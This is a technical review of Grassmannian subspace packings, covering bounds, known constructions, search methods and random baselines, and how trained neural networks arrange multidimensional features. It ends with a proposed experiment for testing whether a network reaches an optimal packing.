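The Welch bound for lines has a direct counterpart for subspaces, with nearly the same proof. Let F = P₁ + … + P_N be the sum of the projection matrices. Its d eigenvalues add up to Nk. With that sum fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so

tr(F²) ≥ (Nk)²/d

Multiplying out F² gives N terms tr(PᵢPᵢ) = k and one term tr(PᵢPⱼ) for each ordered pair of different subspaces. Subtracting Nk and dividing by the N(N − 1) ordered pairs gives a lower limit on the average overlap:

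mean of tr(PᵢPⱼ) ≥ k(Nk − d) / (d(N − 1))

The smallest squared chordal distance cannot exceed the average one, which is k minus the mean overlap. Therefore

smallest d_c² ≤ k(d − k)N / (d(N − 1))

This is the simplex bound, which for k = 1 is the Welch bound written as a distance. It is useful only when Nk is larger than d, since otherwise all the subspaces can be mutually perpendicular.

Conway and colleagues guessed the formula from computer results before they could explain it. They noticed that six planes in four dimensions could all be equally far apart, which was surprising because it takes only four numbers to specify such a plane. They then wrote a program to find the lowest-dimensional Euclidean space in which points could have the same pairwise distances as the subspaces in their packings. The dimension was always d(d + 1)/2 − 1, regardless of k.

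The projection matrix P onto a k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space is a point in a Euclidean space. Subtracting (k/d)I from P leaves a symmetric matrix with trace zero, and such matrices form a space of D = d(d + 1)/2 − 1 dimensions. The matrices obtained this way all have length √(k(d − k)/d), so every k-dimensional subspace becomes a point on one sphere. The straight-line distance between two of these points is √2 times the chordal distance between their subspaces. Packing subspaces is therefore a spherical-code problem in D dimensions, except that only some points on the sphere correspond to subspaces.

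Rankin's results for spherical codes then apply. With more than D + 1 points, some pair must be at most 90 degrees apart, which gives the orthoplex bound for N > d(d + 1)/2:

smallest d_c² ≤ k(d − k)/d

A packing attains the simplex bound exactly when its points form a regular simplex with the same centre as the sphere, which requires N ≤ d(d + 1)/2. A packing can attain the orthoplex bound only if N ≤ (d − 1)(d + 2), the number of corners of the cross polytope in D dimensions. Any set of more than d(d + 1)/2 of those corners attains it, provided they all correspond to subspaces. For d = 1,000, the simplex bound applies to up to 500,500 subspaces.

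These are only upper limits, because the points needed to reach them may not correspond to subspaces. For three planes in five dimensions, the simplex bound is 1.8, and the best value Conway and colleagues found is 1.75.

### Planes in four dimensions

For N planes in four dimensions, the simplex bound is N/(N − 1). It applies to up to ten planes, and the orthoplex bound of 1 applies to more than ten. Conway and colleagues began computing such packings after Dianne Cook asked for a well-spread set of planes for displaying projections of high-dimensional data.

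Three planes that attain the bound can be built from the unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Replacing each coordinate c with cI, where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, turns each vector into a 4 × 2 matrix with orthonormal columns, which span a plane. The inner product of −1/2 between any two vectors becomes the matrix −I/2, whose singular values are both 1/2. The minus sign has no effect because negating every vector in a plane gives the same plane. Every pair of planes therefore meets at two 60-degree angles, and d_c² = 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, which equals the bound.

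The same doubling works for any equiangular tight frame. For example, the six diagonals of an icosahedron give six planes in six dimensions. Any two of these planes meet at two angles of 63.43 degrees, so their squared chordal distance is 1.6, which again attains the bound.

Doubling the best packing of lines can, however, give a suboptimal packing of planes. Four lines in a plane, 45 degrees apart, give four planes with a smallest d_c² of 1, below the bound of 4/3. Four equiangular lines in two-dimensional complex space give a better set. Each complex line is a plane in four real dimensions, because a complex number has a real and an imaginary part. Both angles between any two of these planes are 54.74 degrees, so the set attains the bound.

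For larger sets, it helps to describe each plane by two points, one on each of two ordinary spheres. Reversing both points gives the same plane. If the points on one sphere are φ apart for two planes, and those on the other sphere are ψ apart, Conway and colleagues' formula is

d_c² = 1 − cos φ cos ψ

Ten planes attain the bound of 10/9. On each sphere, the ten points representing them and their opposites form a prism with ten-sided ends. The points are matched between the spheres so that cos φ cos ψ is −1/9 for every pair of planes. All the planes are therefore equally far apart, but some pairs meet at angles of about 34 and 63 degrees, others at 22 and 80, and the rest at 19 and 90.

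Eighteen planes attain the bound of 1. Pairing each octahedron corner on one sphere with each octahedron corner on the other gives 36 combinations, and because of the reversal, each plane corresponds to two of them. The cosines are all 1, 0 or −1. For two different planes their product is 0 or −1, so d_c² is 1 or 2.

The table gives the smallest squared chordal distance in each case. The figures for random planes are estimates based on cos φ and cos ψ being independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

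| Planes | Upper bound | Best known | Random planes, on average | Smallest principal angle in a packing that attains the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 60° |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 26.6° |
| 10 | 1.111 | 1.111 | 0.25 | 19.5° |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0° |

These packings would therefore not arise by chance. Nine planes are an odd exception, because the best value in the tables, 1.1231, falls just short of the bound of 1.125. At 19 planes, one more than the largest number that can meet the orthoplex bound, the best value drops to 0.9091.

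The last column shows how much the choice of distance matters. Some of the eighteen planes share a line, and a value of one feature along that line couldn't be distinguished from a value of another. By spectral distance, this is the worst possible packing. Dhillon and colleagues searched for packings by spectral distance and found six planes with no angle below 40.9 degrees and ten with none below 30.7.

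A network could reach the chordal optimum without showing a recognisable shape. Conway and colleagues estimate that the solutions for eighteen planes form a roughly 29-dimensional family, and a typical member has principal angles that look random. One could identify such a packing as optimal from its smallest chordal distance, but not by comparing its angles with those of the octahedral solution.

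### Tight fusion frames and equi-isoclinic subspaces

A set of subspaces is a tight fusion frame if it covers all directions evenly, meaning that

P₁ + … + P_N = (Nk/d) I

The average overlap reaches its minimum exactly when this condition holds. As with tight frames of vectors, this is the relevant standard for a linear readout when the features are independent and vary equally in all directions of their subspaces. It is also as weak a test as tightness is for vectors, because features that share a plane can still form a tight fusion frame.

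*Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings* (Kutyniok, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2007) proves that subspaces with equal chordal distances form a tight fusion frame if and only if they attain the simplex bound. The ten planes are an example. The eighteen planes also form a tight fusion frame, but their distances are not all equal.

Kutyniok and colleagues arrived at these sets by studying how to estimate a signal from noisy measurements. Suppose several groups of sensors each record the projection of an unknown signal onto their own subspace. The best linear estimate of the signal has the smallest mean squared error when the subspaces form a tight fusion frame. If some recordings are lost and the estimator stays the same, the error grows. Losing one subspace adds an amount that depends on its dimension, so equal dimensions make every loss equally harmful. Losing two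 adds a further amount proportional to their overlap, so the largest overlap between any two should be as small as possible.

One of their examples has nine planes in six dimensions, with each pair meeting at two 60-degree angles. If signal and noise both have variance 1 in every direction, the formulas give an error of 1.5, against a total signal variance of 6. Losing one plane raises the error to 1.75, and losing any two raises it to 2.06. Three perpendicular planes, each measured three times, are also tight. In that arrangement, losing two measurements of the same plane raises the error to 2.25, and losing measurements of two different planes raises it to 2. The average over all pairs is 2.06 in both arrangements, so the equal distances reduce the worst-case error from losing two measurements but not the average.

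Subspaces are equi-isoclinic if all the principal angles between all pairs are the same, as they are for these nine planes. This is the condition that the spectral distance rewards. Dividing the simplex bound by k gives an upper limit on the smallest squared spectral distance:

smallest sin²θ₁ ≤ (d − k)N / (d(N − 1))

Dhillon and colleagues showed that any packing that attains this limit is equi-isoclinic. Such a packing is also a tight fusion frame and attains the simplex bound, so it is optimal by average overlap, chordal distance and spectral distance. Bodmann (2013), in *Random fusion frames are nearly equiangular and tight*, adds that these packings minimise the worst-case error when up to two subspaces are lost.

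Equi-isoclinic packings are rare. Lemmens and Seidel proved that a d-dimensional space contains at most d(d + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2 + 1 equi-isoclinic subspaces of dimension k, which allows eight planes in four dimensions. Dhillon and colleagues' search attained the spectral limit there with three and four planes, but with five it reached only 0.5, against a limit of 0.625. Fickus (2024), in *Totally symmetric Grassmannian codes*, constructed a new family of equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames by prescribing their symmetries. The maximum number of equi-isoclinic subspaces is still unknown in general, and *Dimension-counting bounds for equi-isoclinic subspaces* (2025) is a recent attempt to bound it.

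### How packings are computed

Conway and colleagues treated the subspaces as repelling particles. They minimised the sum of 1/(d_c − c) over all pairs, starting with c = 0. After every 100 steps, they moved c halfway towards the current smallest distance, so the closest pairs increasingly dominated the sum. They repeated this from several thousand random starts, and also from sets made by adding subspaces to good packings or removing subspaces from them.

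Dhillon and colleagues used a method called alternating projection, which works on a table of overlaps instead of the subspaces. Put all N bases side by side in a matrix X with d rows and Nk columns. The Gram matrix XᵀX then consists of k × k blocks. Each diagonal block is the identity, and each other block contains the overlaps of two subspaces. For a target distance, the matrix has to meet two sets of conditions:

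- Every diagonal block is the identity, and the squared entries of every other block add up to no more than the target allows.
- The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, at most d positive ones, and a trace of Nk. Otherwise it would not correspond to subspaces of a d-dimensional space.

Each set of conditions is easy to impose alone. The method first shrinks every block that is too large, then replaces the result with the nearest matrix that has suitable eigenvalues. The second step usually makes some blocks too large again, so the method alternates between the two up to 5,000 times. For spectral distance, the first step caps the singular values of each block instead of shrinking the whole block.

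The method is not guaranteed to converge. For three to ten planes in four dimensions, it came within 0.0011 of the best squared chordal distances that Conway and colleagues' approach had produced. For twenty planes, it reached only 0.8225, compared with their 0.9091. It also had trouble finding optimal packings that are part of a larger one. For example, removing planes from its set of 17 would have given slightly better sets of 11, 12 and 13 than the ones it found.

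Its spectral results can be much further from the optimum. For nine planes in six dimensions, the search found real planes with a smallest squared spectral distance of 0.6399. The nine planes of Kutyniok and colleagues have 0.75, the theoretical limit. Removing one of them leaves eight planes with a smallest squared distance of at least 0.75, which also beats the search's 0.7191 for eight planes.

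Yap, Roberts and Prabhu (2019), in *Grassmannian Packings in Neural Networks*, initialised the first layer of image classifiers with computed packings. They supplied the packings themselves, so this is not evidence that training would find one.

### Where the tables end

Conway and colleagues searched for packings of up to 55 subspaces, each of at most three dimensions, in spaces of up to 16 dimensions. Their printed table for planes stops at 50 planes in ten dimensions. The hidden layers of language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so most numbers of subspaces have no tabulated optimum, only the bounds.

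The tables also don't always settle whether a packing attains a bound exactly. In over 750 cases, the best distance found appeared to equal a bound, with a ratio above 0.9999999. For planes in ten dimensions, the ratio is 1 to within rounding for 27 planes, 0.99999999 for 28 and 0.999995 for 29. The 27-plane packing probably attains the bound exactly, while the 28-plane packing might attain it or only come very close. *Optimal simplices and codes in projective spaces* (2013) points out that most of the packings reported to attain the simplex bound rested on numerical evidence, and gives a technique for proving that many such packings exist. *Constructing spherical designs using tight t-fusion frames* (2026) derives conditions that rule out certain equally spaced sets of planes.

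Some exact packings exist in much larger spaces. Hardin and Sloane's *A Group-Theoretic Framework for the Construction of Packings in Grassmannian Spaces* describes infinite families of packings of subspaces whose dimensions are powers of 2, some of them provably optimal. One family has d² + d − 2 subspaces of dimension d/2 in d-dimensional space and attains the orthoplex bound. In 1,024 dimensions, that is 1,049,598 subspaces of 512 dimensions each. However, a feature that filled half of a model's space would be very unusual.

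### Random subspaces

The average projection matrix of a random k-dimensional subspace is (k/d)I, because no direction is preferred. The average overlap tr(PQ) of two random subspaces is therefore (k/d) × k = k²/d. The minimum possible average is lower by a fraction of

(d/k − 1) / (N − 1)

which is approximately d/(Nk) when N is large and k is small compared with d. What matters is how many times over the subspaces could fill the space. For 5,000 planes in 1,000 dimensions, random placement gives an average overlap of 0.0040, and the minimum is 0.0036, or 10% less. With ten times as many planes the difference would be 1%, so average overlap is as poor a test for subspaces as it is for single vectors.

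Random subspaces are also a natural baseline for the orthoplex bound, because k(d − k)/d is the average squared chordal distance between two of them. With more than d(d + 1)/2 subspaces, no arrangement can keep the squared distance between every pair above this average.

The overlaps of individual pairs vary much more than the average does, but this variation shrinks relative to the mean as the subspaces get larger. When k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation of tr(PQ) is about √2/k times its mean, which is 141% for lines, 71% for planes and 14% for ten-dimensional subspaces. Bodmann proved that random subspaces are very likely to be nearly tight and nearly equally spaced when k grows in proportion to d and Nk is much larger than d. This result doesn't cover planes in a large space, where equal distances would still be strong evidence of structure.

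Good packings of planes are easiest to tell from random ones by their largest overlap, without converting it into a distance. Among 5,000 random planes in 1,000 dimensions, the closest pair has an overlap of about 0.038, more than ten times the 0.0036 that every pair would have if the planes attained the simplex bound. Yet the corresponding squared chordal distances, 1.962 and 1.996, differ by less than 2%.

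## Networks trained on grouped and multidimensional features

Subspace packings are relevant to a network only if some of its features need more than one dimension. The day of the week may be such a feature. A language model could give each day its own direction, or place all seven in order around a circle in one plane.

### What counts as a multidimensional feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that separates such features from bundles of simpler ones. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector of k numbers to some of the inputs. The feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split those numbers into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

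- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, in which b is zero on a fixed share of the inputs and those inputs form a separate, lower-dimensional piece. Dog breeds with one direction each are an example, since only one breed is present at a time.

A multidimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two statistically independent groups or places a substantial share of its points in a lower-dimensional subspace. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no line contains more than a few of the points.

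Real data seldom fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations and the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around a line. The days of the week in GPT-2 score 0.95 bits and 47.5%, which places them between a synthetic irreducible feature (2.68 bits and 18%) and a synthetic mixture (0.37 bits and 64%). They were still among the best-scoring candidates in GPT-2.

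Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features by grouping sparse autoencoder vectors with high cosine similarity. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components, while the first tracks intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a three-dimensional cone. Comparing such features with a packing therefore requires deciding whether k is 2 or 3.

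This method can't show how well the subspaces are packed. It puts two dictionary vectors in different groups only if their similarity is below a threshold, so the groups it finds are nearly orthogonal by construction.

### How many nearly orthogonal subspaces fit

Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition in which an activation is a sum of a few irreducible features from a set of many more than d. Each feature has its own subspace, and any two unit vectors from different subspaces have an inner product of at most δ in absolute value. The cosine of the smallest principal angle between any two of these subspaces is therefore at most δ, so the relevant distance is the spectral one.

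They prove that the number of such subspaces can grow exponentially with d. Their construction takes a large set of nearly orthogonal vectors and cuts it into batches of k, each of which spans one subspace. Small overlaps between individual vectors can add up when a unit vector combines all k of them, so the vectors have to be closer to orthogonal than the subspaces. This gives at least

(1/k) exp(C₁ d δ² / k²)

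subspaces for some constant C₁. Their proof also gives an upper limit of exp(C₂ (d − k) δ² ln(1/δ)), although the theorem itself prints a different exponent. Engels and colleagues note the large gap between the two and suggest that, if the lower one is nearly tight, models have a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

Random subspaces show that the lower bound is not tight. For two random k-dimensional subspaces, the cosine of the smallest principal angle is around 2√(k/d), and the probability that it exceeds this value by t falls roughly as exp(−c d t²). Once δ is at least 4√(k/d), random sampling can produce on the order of exp(c′ d δ²) subspaces, with no k² in the exponent. For planes and δ = 0.2, meeting this condition requires about 800 dimensions. In a space that large, using a plane instead of a line reduces a model's capacity much less than the bound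 suggests.

### Groups of mutually exclusive features

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on independent groups of features, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. In the main experiment, two groups of 20 features shared 12 dimensions. The features in each group were all zero on 25% of inputs. On the rest, one feature from the group, chosen at random, had a value between 0 and 1.

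After training, every feature was orthogonal to every feature in the other group, while features in the same group overlapped. Each group occupied about five dimensions, and the network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. Two random five-dimensional subspaces in 12 dimensions have an average overlap tr(PQ) of 2.08, out of a possible 5, so chance doesn't explain the zero overlap between the groups.

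The loss explains how networks arrange grouped features. Features in the same group are never active together, so the ReLU and a negative bias can remove much of their interference. Features in different groups are often active together, and any overlap between them then distorts both outputs.

Huang and Hahn also varied the groups, the width and the probability that a group is silent:

| Group sizes | Dimensions | Group silent | Variance unexplained | Subspaces of different groups |
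|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 0% | 2.8% | Orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | 5.9% | Orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 50% | 2.8% | Orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | 3.5% | Slight overlap |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 25% | 16.6% | The two groups of 15 overlap |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 25% | 6.6% | Close to orthogonal |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 25% | 1.6% | Close to orthogonal |
| 80, 80 | 32 | 25% | 2.5% | Orthogonal |
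| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 25% | 3.3% | Orthogonal |

The slight overlap at 75% silence fits this explanation. Exactly one of the two groups is active on 37.5% of inputs at both 25% and 75% silence, but the share of inputs with both active falls from 56% to 6%, so overlap between the groups adds much less to the loss.

The main run probably wasn't at its optimum. When the groups are orthogonal, the error an active feature causes hardly depends on how often the other group is silent, so the first three rows should have about the same minimum. Yet the main run left twice as much variance unexplained as the runs on either side of it, which Huang and Hahn trained until convergence. Two five-dimensional subspaces also leave two of the 12 dimensions unused, and using them would presumably have lowered the loss.

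None of this tests packing, because the networks could make all the subspaces orthogonal, so none had to overlap.

The exception is the run with four groups in ten dimensions, which were too few for every group to have its own subspace. The two groups of five had separate subspaces, while those of the two groups of 15 overlapped. A feature in a group of 15 is active a third as often as one in a group of five, so errors on it add less to the average loss. An equally spaced packing is therefore not the right standard for this run, and Huang and Hahn give no angles for the overlapping pair.

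When features are crowded, a group can also occupy fewer dimensions, because 20 mutually exclusive features can fit into either five or six dimensions, with different amounts of error. In a Grassmannian packing, the subspace dimension k is fixed, but here training determines it.

Huang and Hahn suggest thinking of each group as one irreducible feature, because its members depend on each other and not on other groups. But under the definition of Engels and colleagues, a group with one direction per member is a mixture, like the dog breeds. Huang and Hahn's experiment concerns subspaces filled with separate one-dimensional features, which do not necessarily behave like a circle.

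Huang and Hahn then looked for similar subspaces in language models. Their method rotates the activation space and divides the coordinates into blocks so that, within each block, activations lie close to their nearest neighbours. In five tests on GPT-2 Small, they changed one piece of information, such as the previous token, and measured how far the effect was concentrated in a few blocks. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (fully concentrated), the method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. This supports the idea that models keep different kinds of information in different subspaces. But the method only considers orthogonal blocks, so it couldn't have found a packing of overlapping ones.

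### What correlated features do

Independent groups end up orthogonal because overlap between them only makes reconstruction less accurate. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that overlap can help when features are correlated. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on data recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of Wikipedia text. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, interference from one helps the autoencoder reconstruct the other more accurately.

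In a small experiment, a ReLU autoencoder learned 12 features correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle, as a linear autoencoder does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them all orthogonal.

In six dimensions, six opposite pairs form the cross polytope, which is the optimal spherical code for 12 points. With fewer dimensions, correlations between features move the vectors away from an optimal code. A linear autoencoder minimises its loss by projecting the features onto the directions in which the data vary most. If these are the lowest-frequency waves around the cycle, neighbouring features in four dimensions are only 47 degrees apart. Twelve points in four dimensions can be at least 60 degrees apart, because the 24-cell has 24 vertices with that separation.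 The 12 vectors still form a tight frame, because the rows of W are orthonormal at the optimum.

The results for words were similar. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the 12 months formed a circle when projected onto their top two principal components, and "Christmas" and "summer" were aligned with the months they appear with. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Related words formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the total squared length of the feature vectors. This total is about n when n features are represented separately but only d when they are projected onto d dimensions, so a penalty on large weights favours the projection.

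A circle may also appear without any correlation in the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using city pairs that all appeared equally often. The network learned each city's coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the subspace with the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that subspace. They call such features value-coding because the network represents a number rather than the presence of a word. Circles in networks that do modular addition are also value-coding features.

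This distinction affects what a packing should contain. A value-coding circle fills one plane and counts as one subspace. The circle of month words consists of 12 correlated features that partly share their dimensions, and nearby words such as "Christmas" belong close to it. Prieto and colleagues did not measure angles between such subspaces, but their results imply that correlated features should not all be placed as far apart as possible.

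### Circles and other manifolds in superposition

Several toy models put curved features into superposition, but they don't learn the arrangement. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built data in 128 dimensions by adding up a few points from known manifolds (smooth shapes such as circles), with each manifold in its own randomly placed subspace. They define the manifolds as being in superposition when the dimensions of their subspaces add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them single directions and half curved manifolds. Each manifold needs at least two dimensions, so the subspaces need at least 192 dimensions in total and have to overlap.

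Both studies test whether a second network can recover the manifolds from the data. The subspaces are random by design, so the angles between them are too. Two random planes in 128 dimensions typically have a smallest principal angle of about 81 degrees.

The results still matter for measuring subspaces in trained models. Bhalla and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder represented a manifold with a compact set of vectors only when it used about the right number of latents per input. When it used more, it spread the manifold across many redundant vectors. They also found that similarity between dictionary vectors, which Engels and colleagues used to find their circles, isn't always enough to identify which vectors belong to the same manifold. Statistics on which latents are active together worked better. A grouping error would change the estimated subspace and therefore every principal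 angle computed from it.

Some subspaces measured in language models overlap much more than random subspaces would. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama solves problems with cyclic concepts. It uses a supervised search to find a 16-dimensional subspace for each variable, such as the answer, in each task. Around layers 16 to 20, the answer subspaces of different tasks overlapped far more than 1,000 pairs of random subspaces did. A model that works on one of these tasks at a time can reuse a subspace without interference, and may benefit from reusing the same computation, so this overlap is not necessarily a sign of poor packing.

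*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) likewise compares the smallest principal angle between two concepts' subspaces with the angles for 1,000 random pairs of the same dimensions. Its reference is the fifth percentile, which suits a search for unusually close pairs. A good packing would instead show up as a lack of close pairs, but there is little room to improve on chance. Two random nine-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions already have a smallest angle of about 85 degrees, out of a maximum of 90.

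### When the subspaces have to overlap

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a network on more multidimensional features than can fit orthogonally and compared the learned subspaces with a table of best packings, such as Dhillon and colleagues' table for planes in four dimensions. Two studies from other fields come close.

Wang, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Get the Best of Both Worlds*, trained image classifiers that represent each class by a subspace instead of a vector. The score for a class is the length of the activation's projection onto its subspace. The 1,000 eight-dimensional subspaces would need 8,000 dimensions to be mutually orthogonal, but the activation space has 2,048, so they cannot all be orthogonal. The subspaces started at random and were trained along with the rest of the network.

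Wang and colleagues mapped all eight principal angles for every pair of classes. The smallest angle reflected how similar the classes were, and the largest was close to 90 degrees. The largest angle is not evidence of good packing, because it is above 89 degrees even for random subspaces of this size. The smallest angle would be more informative, since it averages about 84 degrees for random subspaces and no arrangement can keep it above 86.9 degrees for every pair. They show the angles only as colours, but the link with similarity suggests that training brought related classes together instead of spacing all classes equally.

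Accuracy also changed little as the subspaces became more crowded. On ImageNet it was 78.42% with one dimension per class, 79.26% with eight and 78.63% with 32, even though at 32 the classes' dimensions add up to more than 15 times the dimension of the whole space. Even then, a random unit vector in one class's subspace has an average squared projection of only about 0.016 onto a random subspace of another class, so Wang and colleagues' classifiers had little to gain from a better packing at this width.

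The other study comes from wireless communication. Even if a channel mixes a transmitter's signals in an unknown way, the receiver can recognise the subspace they span, so each message can be encoded as a subspace. Fu and Le Ruyet (2021), in *Grassmannian Constellation Design for Noncoherent MIMO Systems Using Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with cross-entropy loss to send 256 messages through a simulated noisy channel. It learned one two-dimensional subspace of four-dimensional complex space for each message.

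Here the subspaces overlap heavily, since at most two of them can be orthogonal. Fu and Le Ruyet compared the learned set with sets from conventional designs, including two general-purpose methods. The average distance between subspaces was almost the same as for those two methods, but the learned set resulted in fewer errors. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, its advantage over the conventional designs was equivalent to making the signal 0.7 to 1.1 decibels stronger.

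The average distance is almost useless for judging packing in this case, because 256 random subspaces of this kind have an average overlap tr(PQ) of 1, and the lowest possible average is 0.996. The error rates are more informative, because they show that training found a set better suited to the channel than designs based on distance. Fu and Le Ruyet do not compare the smallest distance with a packing bound or table, so it is unclear how close the learned set is to the best packing.

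### Packings imposed by design

Yap and colleagues initialised colour-image classifiers with computed packings. Each first-layer kernel in these networks has three input channels, and its weights for those channels can be treated as three vectors that span a subspace. For a ResNet18 with 7 × 7 kernels, they placed 64 three-dimensional subspaces in 49 dimensions, using the Fubini–Study distance. They then either froze these weights or let training change them.

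Without weight decay, accuracy on a ten-class image dataset was 90.7% when training began from an ordinary random start, 92.4% when it began from the packing, and 90.8% when the packing was frozen. With weight decay, the figures were 90.4%, 91.8% and 91.6%. In a smaller network, the packing raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.6% to 41.1% after one pass through the data. The advantage depended on the optimiser, and with Adam the frozen packing did worse than the ordinary start.

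The distances between the subspaces may not have caused these gains. The ordinary initialization uses independent random weights, so it differs from the packing in the shape of each kernel as well as in the spacing between kernels. A fairer control would use random subspaces with orthonormal bases and the same scale. Their average overlap would be 0.18, compared with a minimum of 0.14 for any 64 such subspaces. The trainable version also did better than the frozen one in both ResNet18 comparisons, so the packing's weights were probably not exactly the best ones for the task.

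## How to test a trained model for optimal packing

A small experiment would be enough to make the missing comparison between a network's crowded subspaces and a table of best packings. The same steps apply to a language model, but its features are much harder to find.

### The procedure

1. Work out which standard the loss rewards, before training anything.
2. Find the best known value, or a bound, for the same number of features and dimensions.
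3. Score random vectors or subspaces of that number and dimension.
4. Apply the whole measuring method to an untrained copy of the model.
5. Score the trained model and calculate how much of the gap it closes:

share of gap closed = (trained − random) / (best − random)

A share of 0 means equal to random, 1 means as good as the best known arrangement, and a negative share means worse than random. The formula works whether higher or lower scores are better.

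Researchers need the untrained copy whenever they have to estimate the features. If it scores differently from random subspaces, the estimation method itself creates structure, and the untrained score should replace the random one in the formula. Borobia and colleagues needed this second baseline in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* because fitting an autoencoder to a random model already produced some excess. Before training their 400-neuron networks, they also recorded a predicted limit of 10.79 active features, and they then measured 10.51.

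A test should report the average overlap, the closest pair and the full histogram of overlaps, because they can lead to different conclusions. The share of the gap between random and best packings that a model closes is unreliable when that gap is small. If random and best differ by 2%, a measurement error of 1% shifts the share by 50 percentage points.

### Planes in four dimensions

Take N features, each with a value xᵢ made of two numbers. When a feature is active, its value points in a random direction and has a length between 0 and 1. With 0.1 active features per input on average, about 95% of the non-empty inputs have exactly one. The network squeezes everything into four dimensions and reads each feature back:

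h = Σ Aᵢxᵢ, yᵢ = Aᵢᵀh, x′ᵢ = max(0, |yᵢ| − b) yᵢ/|yᵢ|

Training minimises the squared difference between xᵢ and x′ᵢ. Each Aᵢ is a 4 × 2 matrix whose columns span the feature's plane. The columns should stay perpendicular and equally long. Otherwise, the network could drop one of a feature's two directions, which would reduce its plane to a line.

The decoder sets a readout yᵢ to zero if its length is below the threshold b, and otherwise shortens it by b. Rotating the basis within a plane rotates yᵢ but doesn't change its length, so the loss depends only on the planes, the scale and the threshold. An ordinary ReLU would act on each coordinate of yᵢ separately, so it could never output a negative coordinate, and its errors would depend on which basis the network learned. To represent signed values, the network would have to split each coordinate into a positive and a negative part, each with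 its own vector, and the problem would again be a spherical-code problem.

The lengths of the values have to vary. If they were all 1, the network could make b very large and set the squared length of each column to 1 + b, which would make the active feature's output exact. Any other feature that picked up a fraction ρ of the signal would have a readout of length (1 + b)ρ. For any ρ under 1, this is below b once b is large enough, so almost any arrangement would have zero loss.

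The next step is to identify which packing this loss favors. A threshold removes small false signals and lets large ones through. The largest false signal comes from a value that points along the direction closest to another plane, so the smallest principal angle matters most. This is also true of the spectral distance, so the loss does not favor the chordal packing.

Conway and colleagues describe each plane by a point on each of two spheres, which makes it easy to construct planes whose smallest principal angle is large. If all the planes share a point on the first sphere, both principal angles between any two planes equal half the angle between their points on the second. Placing those second points at the corners of an octahedron gives six planes. Both principal angles are 45 degrees for twelve of the pairs and 90 degrees for the other three.

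The table compares arrangements of six features. It gives the average loss per feature for inputs with one active feature, at the best shared scale and threshold. A dropped feature has a loss of 1.

| Arrangement | Principal angles | Smallest d_c² | Loss, threshold on one value | Loss, threshold on an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chordal packing | 26.6° and 90° | 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Octahedral planes | 45° twice or 90° twice | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
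| Four equally spaced planes, two features dropped | 54.7° twice | 1.33 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Random planes | Varied | 0.40 | 0.65 | about 0.54 |

With the decoder above, the chordal optimum has a higher loss than the octahedral planes, and even than dropping two features. Someone who checked only the chordal table would report that a network with the octahedral planes had closed 75% of the gap but missed the optimum.

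In a second version of the experiment, chordal distance is the right measure of a packing. Each input contains, say, 50 values for the active feature, all of equal length but in independent directions, and the decoder thresholds the root-mean-square length of the 50 readouts. For an inactive feature, this length is close to √(tr(PᵢPⱼ)/2) times the signal, so only the chordal distance matters. With a large number of values, the chordal packing has the lowest loss, as the last column shows. Running both versions would show whether the trained packing changes when the optimal one does.

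Tests with three and four planes are useful for checking the setup, because in each case one arrangement is best by both distances. For 11 to 18 planes, the largest minimum d_c² that Conway and colleagues found is always 1, so a network with twelve features could reach it with any twelve planes from their 18-plane arrangement. Even for six planes, they found two different sets that attain the bound.

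The spectral version needs its own reference values, which can be taken from the shared-point construction. The smallest angles in this construction are a few degrees larger than those Dhillon and colleagues found by search. They are 45 degrees for six planes and 33.1 degrees for ten planes, the latter being half the best known angle for ten points on an ordinary sphere.

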